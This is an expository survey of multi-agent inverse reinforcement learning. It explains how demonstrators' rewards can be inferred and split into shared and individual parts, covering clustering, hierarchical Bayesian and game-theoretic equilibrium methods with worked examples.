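# Inverse reinforcement learning from several agents: separating shared rewards from individual ones

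## The problem: one demonstrator, many rewards; many demonstrators, more unknowns

Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of machine-learning methods for inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer writes a reward function, a rule that scores every action in every situation, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that earns a high total score. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that would explain observed behaviour. Researchers have applied it to taxi drivers' route choices and to animal behaviour.

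Most methods assume a single demonstrator, the agent whose recorded behaviour is the data. Real data sets rarely come from one person. A traffic recording may contain thousands of drivers, who all avoid collisions, but some are in more of a hurry than others. We would like to separate what the drivers have in common from what is particular to each. This is hard, partly because of a problem that already arises with one demonstrator.

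### The decision process and its inverse

The standard setting is a Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in some state s (a driver's position and the traffic around her) and picks an action a (brake, overtake). The agent receives a reward r(s,a), and the environment moves to a new state s′ with transition probability P(s′|s,a). A reward t steps ahead is weighted by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and below 1, so later rewards count for less. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent seeks a policy that maximizes the expected return, which is the sum of discounted rewards.

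Two further quantities do most of the work in what follows. The value V(s) is the expected return from state s onward, and Q(s,a) is the expected return after taking action a in s:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′)

where the sum runs over the possible next states.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, trace inverse reinforcement learning to Rudolf Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether one can recover the coefficients of a cost function by watching an optimal controller, and to economists in the 1970s who wanted to estimate utility functions. Russell (1998) brought the problem into machine learning in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, partly to build computational models of human and animal behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, then defined it as extracting the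 reward function from observed, optimal behaviour in a Markov decision process.

Ng and Russell began by describing all the reward functions under which a given policy is optimal, which later authors call the feasible reward set. This set is large and always contains the reward that is zero everywhere, since every policy is optimal under it. To choose among the feasible rewards, they used a heuristic that prefers one that makes the observed policy beat the alternatives by as much as possible. A linear program can then compute a definite answer, but the preference comes from the analyst rather than the data.

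Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the usual reason for learning a reward instead of copying the policy. Even a small change in the environment, such as noisier transitions, can make a learned policy useless, while the reward function still applies. This is true of the reward the demonstrator actually pursues, but not necessarily of whichever reward in the feasible set an algorithm returns.

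### Potential shaping

One source of ambiguity survives any amount of data. Take any function v that assigns a number to each state, and add to the reward

v(s) − γ Σ P(s′|s,a) v(s′).

This is potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) introduced in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* as a way to speed up learning. (They use the opposite sign, which makes no difference because v is arbitrary.) The addition leaves optimal behaviour unchanged because it telescopes. On entering a state the agent loses the discounted v of that state, and on the next step it gets v back, which is the same amount after discounting. Over a whole trajectory only the v of the starting state remains, and no action can affect that. Shaping therefore raises Q(s,a) by v(s) for every action in s, which leaves the ranking of the actions unchanged.

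Klassen (2016), in lecture slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives an example of what goes wrong with other kinds of bonus. In 1998, two researchers training a simulated bicycle rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. It learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. A shaping bonus would have subtracted as much for riding away as it added for riding towards the goal. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that any change to the reward other than shaping or rescaling by a positive factor can make the wrong policy optimal in some environment.

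This is useful to an engineer designing rewards but a problem for someone trying to infer them, because two rewards that differ only by shaping produce the same behaviour and cannot be distinguished using any recording of it.

### A demonstrator who makes mistakes

People are not optimal, and a model that assumes they are assigns probability zero to the data at the first slip. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a softer model in which plans with equal reward are equally likely and plans with higher reward are "exponentially more preferred". The version now in common use is maximum causal entropy. As Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe it, the demonstrator maximises its return plus a bonus for randomising between actions. With the bonus weighted by a temperature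 τ, the best policy is

π(a|s) = exp( (Q(s,a) − V(s)) / τ ), with V(s) = τ log Σ exp( Q(s,a) / τ ),

where the sum runs over actions and V and Q now include the bonus.

If one action's Q-value exceeds another's by the temperature τ, the demonstrator is about 2.7 times as likely to choose it. As τ approaches zero, the demonstrator becomes optimal, and at very high τ it chooses almost at random. Doubling both the reward and τ leaves the policy unchanged, so behaviour can determine the reward's scale only relative to τ. With one demonstrator, the analyst can simply set τ to 1. With several, this ambiguity matters more, because a careless person with strong preferences and a careful person with weak ones may act identically.

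Ziebart and colleagues illustrate their model with three equally good routes from A to B, two of which share their first stretch. Their model gives each route a probability of one third. A model that compares only the best continuation after each turn gives the separate route one half and the other two a quarter each, even though the separate route is no better. When the environment is random, "causal" means that the bonus covers only the randomness of the agent's own choices. Gleave and Toyer point out that a bonus for the randomness of whole trajectories would make the model favour actions with uncertain and possibly risky outcomes.

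Economists derived the same formula from a different model. In their dynamic discrete choice models, the agent always picks the best action, but each action's payoff includes a random shock that only the agent sees. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) proves that the two models give identical choice probabilities when the shocks follow a suitably scaled Gumbel distribution. An observer therefore cannot tell whether the agent is randomising or responding to private shocks, but the distinction doesn't matter for inferring the reward.

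To fit the model, Ziebart and colleagues write the reward as a weighted sum of features, such as miles of motorway or number of left turns. The algorithm starts with initial weights, computes the soft policy they imply, and compares that policy's feature totals with those in the data. If the data contain more motorway miles than the policy produces, the algorithm raises the weight on motorways. It repeats these steps until the totals match. Later methods replace the weighted sum with a neural network and often use adversarial training for the comparison, but they mostly keep the same demonstrator model.

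### Every reward that fits

Taking logarithms of the policy above and substituting the definition of Q gives an equation for the reward. The analyst can estimate π and P from a long enough recording, and usually takes γ and τ as known. The only other unknown in the equation is V. Cao and colleagues proved that the data say nothing about it: one may put any function v in its place, and each choice gives exactly one reward under which the observed policy is the demonstrator's soft-optimal policy and v is its value function. The rewards consistent with the demonstrator are therefore exactly

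**r(s,a) = τ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′|s,a) v(s′), with v arbitrary.**

The last two terms are potential shaping, so every reward that fits is a shaped version of one reward, τ log π(a|s). Kang credits the economists Magnac and Thesmar with an equivalent 2002 result. We learn even less about the reward from a strictly optimal demonstrator, since its policy shows which action is best but not by how much.

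A small machine makes this concrete. It has two states, A and B, and two buttons. "Hold" keeps the machine where it is and "move" sends it to the other state. The demonstrator presses "move" 80% of the time in A and "hold" 80% of the time in B. Let τ = 1 and γ = 0.9. There are four unknown rewards, one per button per state. The policy supplies two numbers, one per state, since the two probabilities in a state must add up to 1. That leaves two free numbers, v(A) and v(B). Here are three of the infinitely many solutions:

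| v(A) | v(B) | Hold in A | Move in A | Hold in B | Move in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1.61 | −0.22 | −0.22 | −1.61 |
| 16.09 | 17.63 | 0 | 0 | 1.54 | 1.54 |
| 10 | 0 | −0.61 | 9.78 | −0.22 | −10.61 |

In the top row, the demonstrator likes certain button presses for their own sake. In the middle row, it likes being in B and does not care about buttons. In the bottom row, it gets a large reward for leaving A and a large penalty for going back. All three reward functions produce the same 80/20 behaviour.

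Cao and colleagues count the general case the same way. With n states and k actions, there are nk unknown rewards and n(k − 1) independent numbers in the policy, which leaves n degrees of freedom, one per state. One of these is harmless, because raising v by the same amount in every state only adds a constant to the reward, which never affects behaviour in this setting. Authors who call a reward identifiable usually mean that behaviour determines it up to such a constant.

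The rest of the freedom matters when something changes. Suppose someone swaps the functions of the machine's two buttons. A demonstrator with the top-row reward still presses "move" 80% of the time in A, and now mostly stays there. A demonstrator with the middle-row reward presses "hold" 80% of the time in A, because that button now leads to B. The two rewards fitted the old data equally well but make opposite predictions about the rewired machine.

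Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that this problem extends beyond toy examples. If actions have some effect on what happens next, a reward learned under one discount factor may have the wrong optimal policies under another, however close the two factors are. They prove the same for changed transition probabilities, though in that case they let the reward depend on the next state as well, which allows more rewards to fit the same behaviour. These results considerably weaken the claim that rewards transfer where policies do not, because the true reward transfers but an arbitrary member of the feasible set is not guaranteed to.

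Narrowing the set of possible rewards therefore requires further assumptions or more data. One can assume that the reward depends only on the state. In the two-button machine, this leaves only the middle row, up to a constant, but in other environments it may not be enough. Economists often fix the reward of one action in every state in advance. In a well-known study of bus engines, that action was replacing the engine, whose cost was known. One can also observe experts with the same reward in several sufficiently different environments. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) analyzes this case.

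### Several demonstrators, apart or in a game

The phrase "several agents" covers two different situations, and the literature often runs them together.

Demonstrators may act separately, each in its own copy of the environment. Ziebart and colleagues modelled taxi drivers this way. They collected GPS traces covering more than 100,000 miles from 25 drivers in Pittsburgh over 12 weeks, and modelled each trip as one driver planning a route on a fixed road map, ignoring interactions between taxis in traffic. They also ignored differences between drivers by fitting a single "collective utility function" to all 25. On withheld trips, the model's predicted route matched 79% of the distance driven, on average, against 72% for a rule that picks the fastest route, so pooling drivers can work fairly well for prediction. Ziebart and colleagues also suggest that one could personalise route recommendations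 by watching a single user, which implies that the drivers' rewards differ.

The other situation is a Markov game, where the demonstrators are players who affect one another. All players choose their actions at the same time. The next state, and the reward r_i of each player i, depend on the current state and on everybody's actions. "Optimal" then has no meaning for one player alone, and the usual substitute is some notion of equilibrium:

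- In a **Nash equilibrium**, no player can raise its own expected return by changing its policy while the others keep theirs.
- In a **logit equilibrium**, also known as a quantal response equilibrium, each player follows the soft rule from above, choosing actions with probability proportional to exp(Q_i/τ), where Q_i takes the other players' policies as given. Since everyone's Q depends on everyone else's policy, all the policies have to fit together at once.

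When two drivers meet at a one-lane bridge, it is a Nash equilibrium for either to go while the other waits. A driver who always waits may be patient, or may have learned that the other driver never waits. This ambiguity does not arise when demonstrators act separately, because their choices then do not depend on what they have learned about each other.

There is also more to infer, because a player's reward can depend on the others' actions. With two players and two actions each, a player's reward has four entries per state instead of two, while that player's policy still supplies only one number per state. Potential shaping also remains a source of ambiguity. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2014) proves that it leaves the Nash equilibria of such games unchanged.

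### The shared part and the individual part

In both situations one can write the total reward of demonstrator i as

**r_i = r_0 + b_i**

where r_0 is the shared reward, common to all demonstrators, and b_i is the agent-specific reward, whatever is left. For drivers, r_0 might contain road manners: do not hit anyone, keep your distance, let people merge. The b_i would contain how much each driver minds losing a minute. A courier and a tourist both brake for a pedestrian, but only the courier overtakes the bus.

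The shared reward r_0 is useful on its own. A self-driving car should have the manners of human drivers without the hurry of one courier in the data. A city planner who wants to know how drivers will treat a new junction cares about what most drivers have in common, including those nobody has recorded. Predicting or imitating one particular person requires the sum r_0 + b_i, but r_0 can be learned from other people's data. A navigation app may have only a dozen trips from a new user, which is too few to learn from scratch that people avoid driving into oncoming traffic, but perhaps enough to learn that this user hates motorways.

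Behaviour depends only on the total rewards r_i = r_0 + b_i, so demonstrations can't determine how to split them into shared and individual parts. Adding any function c(s,a) to r_0 and subtracting it from every b_i leaves all the r_i unchanged. For example, if every driver in the data minds losing a minute at least a little, that common minimum of impatience could count as part of the shared manners or as part of each driver's hurry.

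Shaping makes the problem worse because each demonstrator has its own free function v_i. If two people at the two-button machine behave identically, an algorithm could still return the top row of the table for one and the bottom row for the other. Subtracting the two rewards then gives a difference of 10 for pressing "move" in A and 9 for pressing it in B. These differences come entirely from which solution the algorithm picked for each person, though they look like a strong individual preference.

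For N demonstrators acting separately in the same environment, the policies give Nn(k − 1) numbers, while r_0 and the b_i have (N + 1)nk entries in total. That leaves Nn free numbers from shaping and another nk from the split between r_0 and the b_i. Three people at the two-button machine give 6 observed numbers for 16 unknowns. A fourth person would add 2 observations and 4 unknowns, so recording more people does not determine the rewards unless something else restricts the b_i.

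## 2011 to 2012: Grouping separate demonstrators, or tying them with a common prior

The simplest restriction on the agent-specific rewards is to set them all to zero, as Ziebart and colleagues did with their taxi drivers. If the demonstrators want very different things, the single reward fitted to all of them may not describe any of them.

Suppose a road has three lanes, numbered −1, 0 and 1 from left to right. On each trip a driver chooses a lane with temperature 1, and the reward is w times the lane's number. Anna has w = −3, so she takes the left lane on 95% of her trips and the middle lane on most of the rest. Ben has w = 3 and favors the right lane just as strongly. Their average lane is 0, so matching features on the pooled recordings gives w = 0, which describes a driver who has no lane preference and takes the middle lane on a third of her trips. A separate reward for each lane would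 fit the pooled frequencies exactly, but it would describe a driver who likes both outer lanes equally and keeps switching between them, which neither Anna nor Ben does.

One could instead fit a reward to each demonstrator separately, but a single recording often contains too little data for a reliable estimate. Three early methods take an approach between pooling all the demonstrators and fitting each one alone.

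### A few distinct rewards

*Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions* (Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues, 2011) assumes that at most K distinct rewards produced the data. Each trajectory, meaning one recorded sequence of states and actions, follows one of these rewards, but nobody has labelled which. The method uses expectation-maximisation, a standard statistical technique for missing data. It starts from random guesses, then alternates between estimating the labels from the current rewards and using those labels to fit one reward per group.

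Write the reward of cluster j as a weighted sum of features with weights θ_j, let π_j be the soft policy it implies, and let ρ_j be the share of trajectories in the cluster. The E step computes the probability that trajectory i belongs to cluster j:

z_ij = ρ_j ∏ π_j(a|s) / Z_i

where the product runs over the trajectory's state-action pairs and Z_i makes the probabilities add up to 1. The M step then updates the clusters:

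- ρ_j becomes the average of z_ij over all trajectories.
- θ_j becomes the set of weights that maximises Σ_i z_ij Σ log π_θ(a|s), where the inner sum runs over the steps of trajectory i.

The second update is ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, except that each trajectory counts in proportion to its probability of belonging to the cluster.

Suppose the algorithm starts on the three-lane road with two equally large clusters, at w = −0.5 and w = 0.5. A recording with two trips in the left lane and one in the middle is e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely under w = −0.5, so it belongs to that cluster with probability 0.88. The M step weights the recording by that probability, the two values of w move apart, and the next E step assigns recordings to clusters with probabilities closer to 0 or 1. The procedure can still converge to a bad grouping if the initial guesses are poor.

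Babeş-Vroman and colleagues first tried this on a 5 × 5 grid with puddles. One simulated expert avoided the puddles on its way to the goal and supplied 5 trajectories, while another ignored them and supplied 7. With K set to 5, the algorithm produced two distinct policies and three copies, and it separated the experts correctly. One of the second expert's paths was ambiguous, and the algorithm assigned it a 0.3 probability of coming from the first expert.

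They then asked a person to drive a simulated highway car in four styles, which differed in whether the driver avoided or sought collisions and whether he minded leaving the road. To test the algorithm, they gave it a new recording in one of these styles. It computed the probability that the recording belonged to each cluster, averaged the clusters' rewards weighted by those probabilities, and found the best policy for the averaged reward. This did better than learning from the new recording alone or pooling it with all the old ones.

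### A population of rewards

People may not fall into a few exact types. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011), in *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, let every demonstrator have a different reward, but assume that all the rewards come from one unknown distribution. Their hierarchical Bayesian model has three levels:

1. Draw a distribution ψ over reward functions from a hyperprior, which expresses the analyst's initial beliefs about the population.
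2. For each demonstrator i, draw a total reward r_i from ψ, and draw a temperature τ_i from another common distribution.
3. Let demonstrator i choose actions with probability proportional to exp(Q*_i(s,a)/τ_i), where Q*_i is the optimal Q-function for r_i.

The simplest version of the algorithm infers rewards from the recorded actions by simulating many populations, each with a reward and a temperature for every demonstrator. It weights each population by the probability that its members would have acted as recorded. The estimate for demonstrator i is the weighted average of the simulated rewards r_i. Each demonstrator's actions affect the weights and therefore the estimates for the others.

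Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf use non-negative rewards that add up to 1 over the states. This only partly separates the reward from the temperature, although they say it does so clearly. In a world with two states, rewards of 0.6 and 0.4 at temperature 1 produce the same behaviour as 0.55 and 0.45 at temperature 0.5, so any preference between them has to come from the prior.

In their main experiment, they generated random decision processes with a different reward for each of 20 tasks, and gave the algorithm one 50-step demonstration per task. They measured how much value the resulting policies lost compared with the optimal ones, averaged over 100 runs. A model with one common reward beat the noisy demonstrators, and the hierarchical model did clearly better than both. Its advantage grew as they added tasks, while the common-reward model slowly got worse. The test favoured the hierarchical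 model, because the simulated rewards came from the same kind of hierarchy that it assumes.

### How the group pulls on an individual

When a demonstrator has little data, such a model moves the estimate of their reward towards the group's, which statisticians call shrinkage. A simpler model than Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf's shows the effect. A driver chooses between a motorway and a back road, and w is the motorway's extra reward. With temperature 1, she takes the motorway with probability 1/(1 + exp(−w)). Suppose we have learned from other drivers' data that w is normally distributed with mean 2 and standard deviation 1. A typical driver, with w = 2, then takes the motorway 88% of the time.

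The estimate for a new driver is the w that maximises

m·w − n·log(1 + exp(w)) − (w − 2)²/2

where m of her n trips used the motorway. The first two terms measure the fit to her trips, and the last penalises distance from the group. Here is what happens to a driver who avoids motorways:

| Her trips | On the motorway | w from her data alone | w with the group prior | Implied motorway use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
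| 0 | 0 | none | 2.00 | 88% |
| 3 | 0 | −∞ | 0.29 | 57% |
| 10 | 1 | −2.20 | −0.58 | 36% |
| 100 | 10 | −2.20 | −1.83 | 14% |

After three trips, an estimate from her data alone would give her an infinite dislike of motorways, which is absurd, and the prior prevents this. After ten trips, the prior still moves her estimate a long way, and if she really does use motorways only 10% of the time, 36% is a poor prediction. Shrinkage reduces the average error across the population but makes estimates for its unusual members less accurate. A full hierarchical model also estimates the prior's mean and spread from the data. If the recorded drivers vary a lot, the estimated spread is large and the pull is weak.

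According to *Maximum Entropy Multi-Task Inverse RL* (2020), Gleave and Habryka assumed in 2018 that most tasks' rewards lie close to the mean across tasks, and added an explicit penalty to maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning for rewards far from that mean.

### An unknown number of rewards

Choi and Kim (2012), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions*, object that the method of Babeş-Vroman and colleagues requires the analyst to choose K, and that Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf do not try to group trajectories with the same reward. Choi and Kim's model also draws rewards from an unknown common distribution, but it gives that distribution a Dirichlet process prior. Distributions drawn from a Dirichlet process are discrete, so several trajectories can receive exactly the same reward.

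If n other trajectories already have clusters, the prior assigns a further one to an existing cluster of size n_j with probability n_j/(n + α), and to a new cluster with probability α/(n + α). A larger concentration parameter α makes new clusters more likely. With α = 1 and eleven other trajectories in clusters of 6 and 5, the probabilities are 6/12 and 5/12 for the existing clusters and 1/12 for a new cluster.

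The algorithm repeats two steps many times:

1. For each trajectory, propose a cluster using the rule above, and draw a random reward if the cluster is new. Accept the move if the proposed reward explains the trajectory at least as well as the current one. Otherwise, accept it with probability equal to the ratio of the two likelihoods.
2. For each cluster, propose a small change to its reward, in the direction that improves the fit plus some noise, and again accept or reject it at random according to how well it does.

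The result is a collection of plausible groupings. The model also assigns some probability to a new trajectory having a reward not seen in the earlier data, which a fixed set of K clusters does not allow.

Choi and Kim tested the method on a simulated highway with three kinds of driver. One drove fast in the left lane, another drove fast in the right lane, and both avoided collisions. The third drove slowly and preferred to hit other cars. Each kind supplied three trajectories of 40 steps. Over ten such data sets, the results were as follows, with standard errors for the lost value:

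| Method | Lost value | Average number of clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Separate fit for each trajectory | 0.52 ± 0.05 | – |
| Expectation-maximisation, K = 3 | 4.53 ± 0.96 | 2.2 |
| Expectation-maximisation, K = 6 | 0.89 ± 0.57 | 3.1 |
| Dirichlet process | 0.35 ± 0.04 | 3.3 |

Expectation-maximisation did worst when K equalled the true number of driver types, because it often got stuck in solutions that merged two types. Extra clusters helped it get out of these solutions, much as in the puddle world. Even with K = 6, it did no better than fitting each trajectory alone, although the error there is too large to conclude that it did worse.

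Choi and Kim also collected 12 trajectories from four players of a Mario Bros. game, who differed in whether they collected coins and killed enemies. The Dirichlet process found five clusters. It split one player's trajectories between two clusters and put one of the coin collector's trajectories in the expert's cluster. Expectation-maximisation mixed up more of the players, even after 100 restarts.

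### What the demonstrators share in these models

In a clustering model, demonstrators in the same cluster have the same total reward, and the algorithm fits each cluster's reward separately. All four Mario players were trying to reach the end of the level, so the reward for reaching it is an obvious candidate for r_0. But the algorithm has to learn that reward separately for each cluster, and when a cluster has little data, it can't use data from the others.

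With a common prior, each demonstrator's data inform the reward estimates for all the others. The population mean is an average preference that may not belong to anyone, so it can't simply be treated as the shared reward r_0, with each person's deviation as b_i. For Anna and Ben, the mean of w is 0. If half the drivers are in a great hurry and half are in none, the mean reward contains a moderate hurry alongside the universal dislike of crashes, and the mean alone doesn't show which of the two everyone shares. Later methods write the shared reward as a separate term in a sum, or combine clusters of individual goals with a constraint that everyone obeys.

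### Students, and the assumptions that remain

Researchers still cluster demonstrators by inferred reward. *Student Subtyping via EM-Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) applied the method to students using tutoring software, with 17 discrete features to describe a student's situation. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (Islam, 2026) extended it to 142 continuous features. Before each probability problem, students chose whether to solve it alone, study a worked solution or work through it with the tutor. Of the 128 students, Islam selected 53 whose test results were high or had improved relative to their classmates, and treated their choices as near-optimal.

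The algorithm found four clusters, of 25, 13, 11 and 4 students. It predicted 79.5% of choices in held-out data, compared with 73.7% for the same method with a single reward. When Islam trained it on 24 students from spring 2021 and tested it on 29 from spring 2022, the figures were 74.5% and 66.9%. So the students seem to choose in several distinct ways that persist from one class to the next. The evidence that they have different rewards is weaker, because the M step fits a policy to each cluster directly and leaves the reward implicit. There are also no true rewards to compare with, and the clusters did not differ significantly in learning outcomes.

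A Dirichlet process only partly solves the problem of choosing the number of clusters. Katupilla and Lakshminath (2026), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling*, reimplemented Choi and Kim's approach in a 10 × 10 grid of coloured objects. With two types of expert, a long run sorted all 20 trajectories correctly, but shorter runs found three or four clusters, depending on α. With three types, agreement with the true grouping fell to between 0.48 and 0.58, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. One grid had no blue objects for the blue-seeking expert to find, so its behaviour overlapped with another expert's even though their rewards differed.

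Clustering can also split one reward into two. Mone, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2026), in *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, group trajectories by similarity of movement before fitting any rewards, which avoids setting K. For a simulated robot arm with six different goals, their method found twelve clusters, because the arm could reach each goal with its elbow bent either way. The split is useful to someone who wants to control the elbow, but the true rewards depended only on the position of the fingertip.

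All three early methods also assume that a demonstrator's reward stays fixed throughout a trajectory. Hausladen, Engel and Schubert (2026), in *Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, examined 50,390 decisions by 2,938 people in repeated games where each player decides how much to contribute to a common pot. They grouped the players by how their contributions changed over time, then fitted a model that could switch between a cooperative and a selfish intention. In their analysis, 21.4% of the players switched frequently. The *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (2026) allows for such switching by assigning each step, rather than each trajectory, to one of K rewards. The analyst must again choose K in advance.

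## 2010 to 2018: Treating the demonstrators as players in a game

Methods based on clustering or common priors fit each demonstrator's reward as though the rest of the world followed fixed rules. When the demonstrators are players in a game, the analyst has to assume some kind of equilibrium, and the inferred rewards depend on which kind.

Suppose that, in the example of the two drivers at the one-lane bridge, Carla crosses first every morning while Dan waits. We can draw different conclusions about their rewards from the same recording, depending on what we assume about how they play. If we assume only a Nash equilibrium, Dan may still strongly prefer to go first. If we assume they are a team that maximises the sum of their rewards, Carla must gain at least as much from going first as Dan would. If we assume each is getting the outcome they like best, Dan prefers waiting.

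### One controller for everybody

Natarajan, Kunapuli and colleagues (2010), in *Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoided equilibria by assuming that a central controller chooses everyone's actions. The controller maximises a weighted sum of the agents' rewards,

θ = w_1 θ_1 + … + w_M θ_M

where θ_i is agent i's reward minus its long-run average. (They maximise average reward per step instead of a discounted sum.) The joint action now plays the part of a single demonstrator's action, so Ng and Russell's approach carries over. The programme maximises the observed joint action's lead over the second-best, minus a penalty on the size of the rewards.

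The analyst must know the weights, because multiplying unknown weights by unknown rewards would make the problem much harder. Natarajan and colleagues set them all equal. Even with known weights, the observed actions constrain only the sum θ. If we add an amount to one agent's reward and subtract the same amount from another's, the controller acts the same way, so we can't tell from its behaviour which agent has which reward.

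They tested the method on simulated traffic lights at four junctions. Each light had 81 states, so modelling them jointly would have required about 40 million. They instead solved a separate programme for each light, which amounts to four single-agent problems. The demonstrations came from hand-written priority rules, under which the number of cars at the junctions grew drastically over time. The learned controller kept that number nearly constant. This is a problem for reward inference, because the method assumes that the demonstrators were already choosing the best actions.

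### Regret instead of optimality

In *Computational Rationalization*, Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell (2011) studied single-round games in which players choose for themselves. They used correlated equilibrium, in which a signal, like a traffic light, picks a joint action. Each player learns only their own part, and no player can gain by disobeying if the others obey. A Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium in which the players act independently.

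Each player's reward is a weighted sum of known features of the outcome, such as travel time and fuel. The weights w are the same for all players, so the players have the same tastes and differ only in what each outcome means for them. A player's regret is the average gain from a rule like "when told to take the motorway, take the back road". Waugh and colleagues look for a predicted distribution σ̂ over joint actions that satisfies

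Regret(σ̂, w) ≤ Regret(σ̃, w) for every w

where σ̃ is the observed distribution and Regret is the largest value over all players and rules. Since nobody knows the true weights, the condition covers all possible ones. Whatever the players want, the prediction gives them no more reason to deviate than their actual play did. This also allows for players who make mistakes, because the prediction only has to be as stable as the data.

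The condition is equivalent to a set of linear constraints, which many distributions satisfy. The method picks the one with maximum entropy, in which joint actions with high regret have exponentially lower probability. The same calculation also gives an estimate of w.

Waugh and colleagues tested their method on seven simulated drivers who each chose among four routes home, which gives 16,384 possible outcomes. The method came close to its best accuracy after 16 observations. Counting how often each outcome occurred became more accurate only after about 10,000. The researchers then added a new highway and predicted the drivers' behaviour without new data. Their method's log-loss (lower is better) was 3.09, compared with 4.18 for a logistic model that used the same features, about 6.8 for uniform guessing and about 2.7 for the true distribution.

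The simulated drivers were following a correlated equilibrium that approximately maximised their total welfare, but the method cannot represent a preference for that equilibrium over others. As the later version of *Computational Rationalization* (2013) acknowledges, the rationality assumption treats players as indifferent between correlated equilibria, so the method would need modification to capture such a preference.

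### Solving for one player at a time

Reddy, Gopikrishna and colleagues (2012), in *Inverse reinforcement learning for decentralized non-cooperative multiagent systems*, considered games with many steps. They assumed that the players were in a Nash equilibrium and that the analyst knew every player's policy. They also wrote each reward as a linear combination of features chosen in advance, according to Song, Ren and colleagues (2018) in *Multi-Agent Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*.

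Knowing the policies makes the problem much simpler. Write a for the joint action, a_i for player i's part of it, and π_−i for the policies of everyone else. Averaging over what the others do gives

Q_i(s,a_i) = Σ π_−i(a_−i|s) [ r_i(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V_i(s′) ]

and the Nash condition is V_i(s) ≥ Q_i(s,a_i) for every state and every action of player i. The only unknown reward in it is r_i. The game therefore splits into one problem per player, each very similar to Ng and Russell's. Cooperation is the special case in which all the r_i are equal.

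Choosing the reward with the largest margin works less well here than with a single demonstrator. In many games the equilibrium requires players to randomise, as a footballer taking a penalty does between left and right. A player who randomises between two actions must value them equally, so the margin in that state is zero under every feasible reward. The rewards can then be ranked only by the penalty on their size, which favours small ones.

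### Pure opponents

In a two-player zero-sum game, r_2 = −r_1, so there is only one reward function to find. The average of the two rewards is zero, and the players have nothing in common to infer. Lin, Beling and Cogill (2014), in *Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Zero-sum Games*, assume that both players follow minimax policies, in which each does as well as possible against the best reply. For fixed policies, both Q and V are linear in the reward r, so the equilibrium conditions are linear too. The programme is

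minimise (r − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (r − μ)

subject to two conditions in every state: player 1 cannot raise its expected return by switching actions, and player 2 cannot lower it. Here μ and C are the mean and covariance of a Gaussian prior on r. The analyst must know both complete policies, the transition probabilities and the discount factor, and has to supply the prior.

That prior does a lot of the work. Lin and colleagues used a soccer game on a 4 × 5 grid, where two players try to carry or shoot the ball into each other's goal. They varied the prior, learned a reward from each version, and let a player with the learned reward compete against one with the true reward. These are the learner's shares of the games that somebody won, when a collision moved the ball to the other player 40% of the time:

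- With a vague guess at the values (having the ball is good) and no links between them, the learner won 0%. A player who moved at random won 23%.
- With a good guess at where the goals are, but still no links, it won 38%.
- With the vague guess plus the knowledge that a shot from a given square is worth the same wherever the opponent stands, and that all non-shooting moves in a given state are worth the same, it won 49.6%.

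Knowing which rewards were equal helped more than having a good guess at their size. Observed play also provides little information about actions that nobody takes. When the ball rarely changed hands, players dribbled instead of shooting from a distance, and Lin and colleagues' estimates of the chance of scoring from each square got worse.

### Five ways to be in equilibrium

A zero-sum game has one value, whichever minimax policies the players choose. Other games can have several equilibria that are worth different amounts to each player. Lin, Adams and Beling (2018), in *Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Certain General-Sum Stochastic Games*, therefore worked with five more specific notions. Applied to the bridge, where Carla crosses and Dan waits, they lead to quite different conclusions:

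| Assumption | What it requires | What follows at the bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian cooperative strategy | The joint action has the highest total reward | Carla going first is worth at least as much in total as Dan going first |
| Adversarial equilibrium | Nash, and neither player loses if the other deviates | Carla would be no worse off if Dan drove onto the bridge too |
| Coordination equilibrium | Nash, and both players get their favourite outcome | Dan likes waiting at least as much as going first |
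| Utilitarian Nash equilibrium | The Nash equilibrium with the highest total | If Dan going first is also an equilibrium, its total is no higher |
| Utilitarian correlated equilibrium | The correlated equilibrium with the highest total | No traffic light that both would obey could raise the total |

In a game with many steps, the same conditions apply to the Q-values in every state. For the first three notions, these conditions are linear in the rewards, and Lin and colleagues again minimise the distance from a Gaussian prior. For the two utilitarian equilibria, they use a linear programme that maximises the players' total value, minus a penalty for how much the total could rise if the players cooperated for one step. Adding up rewards only makes sense if both players' rewards are on the same scale, which a plain Nash equilibrium does not require. The analyst must also know which notion applies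 because the players' actions do not reveal it, as Lin and colleagues point out.

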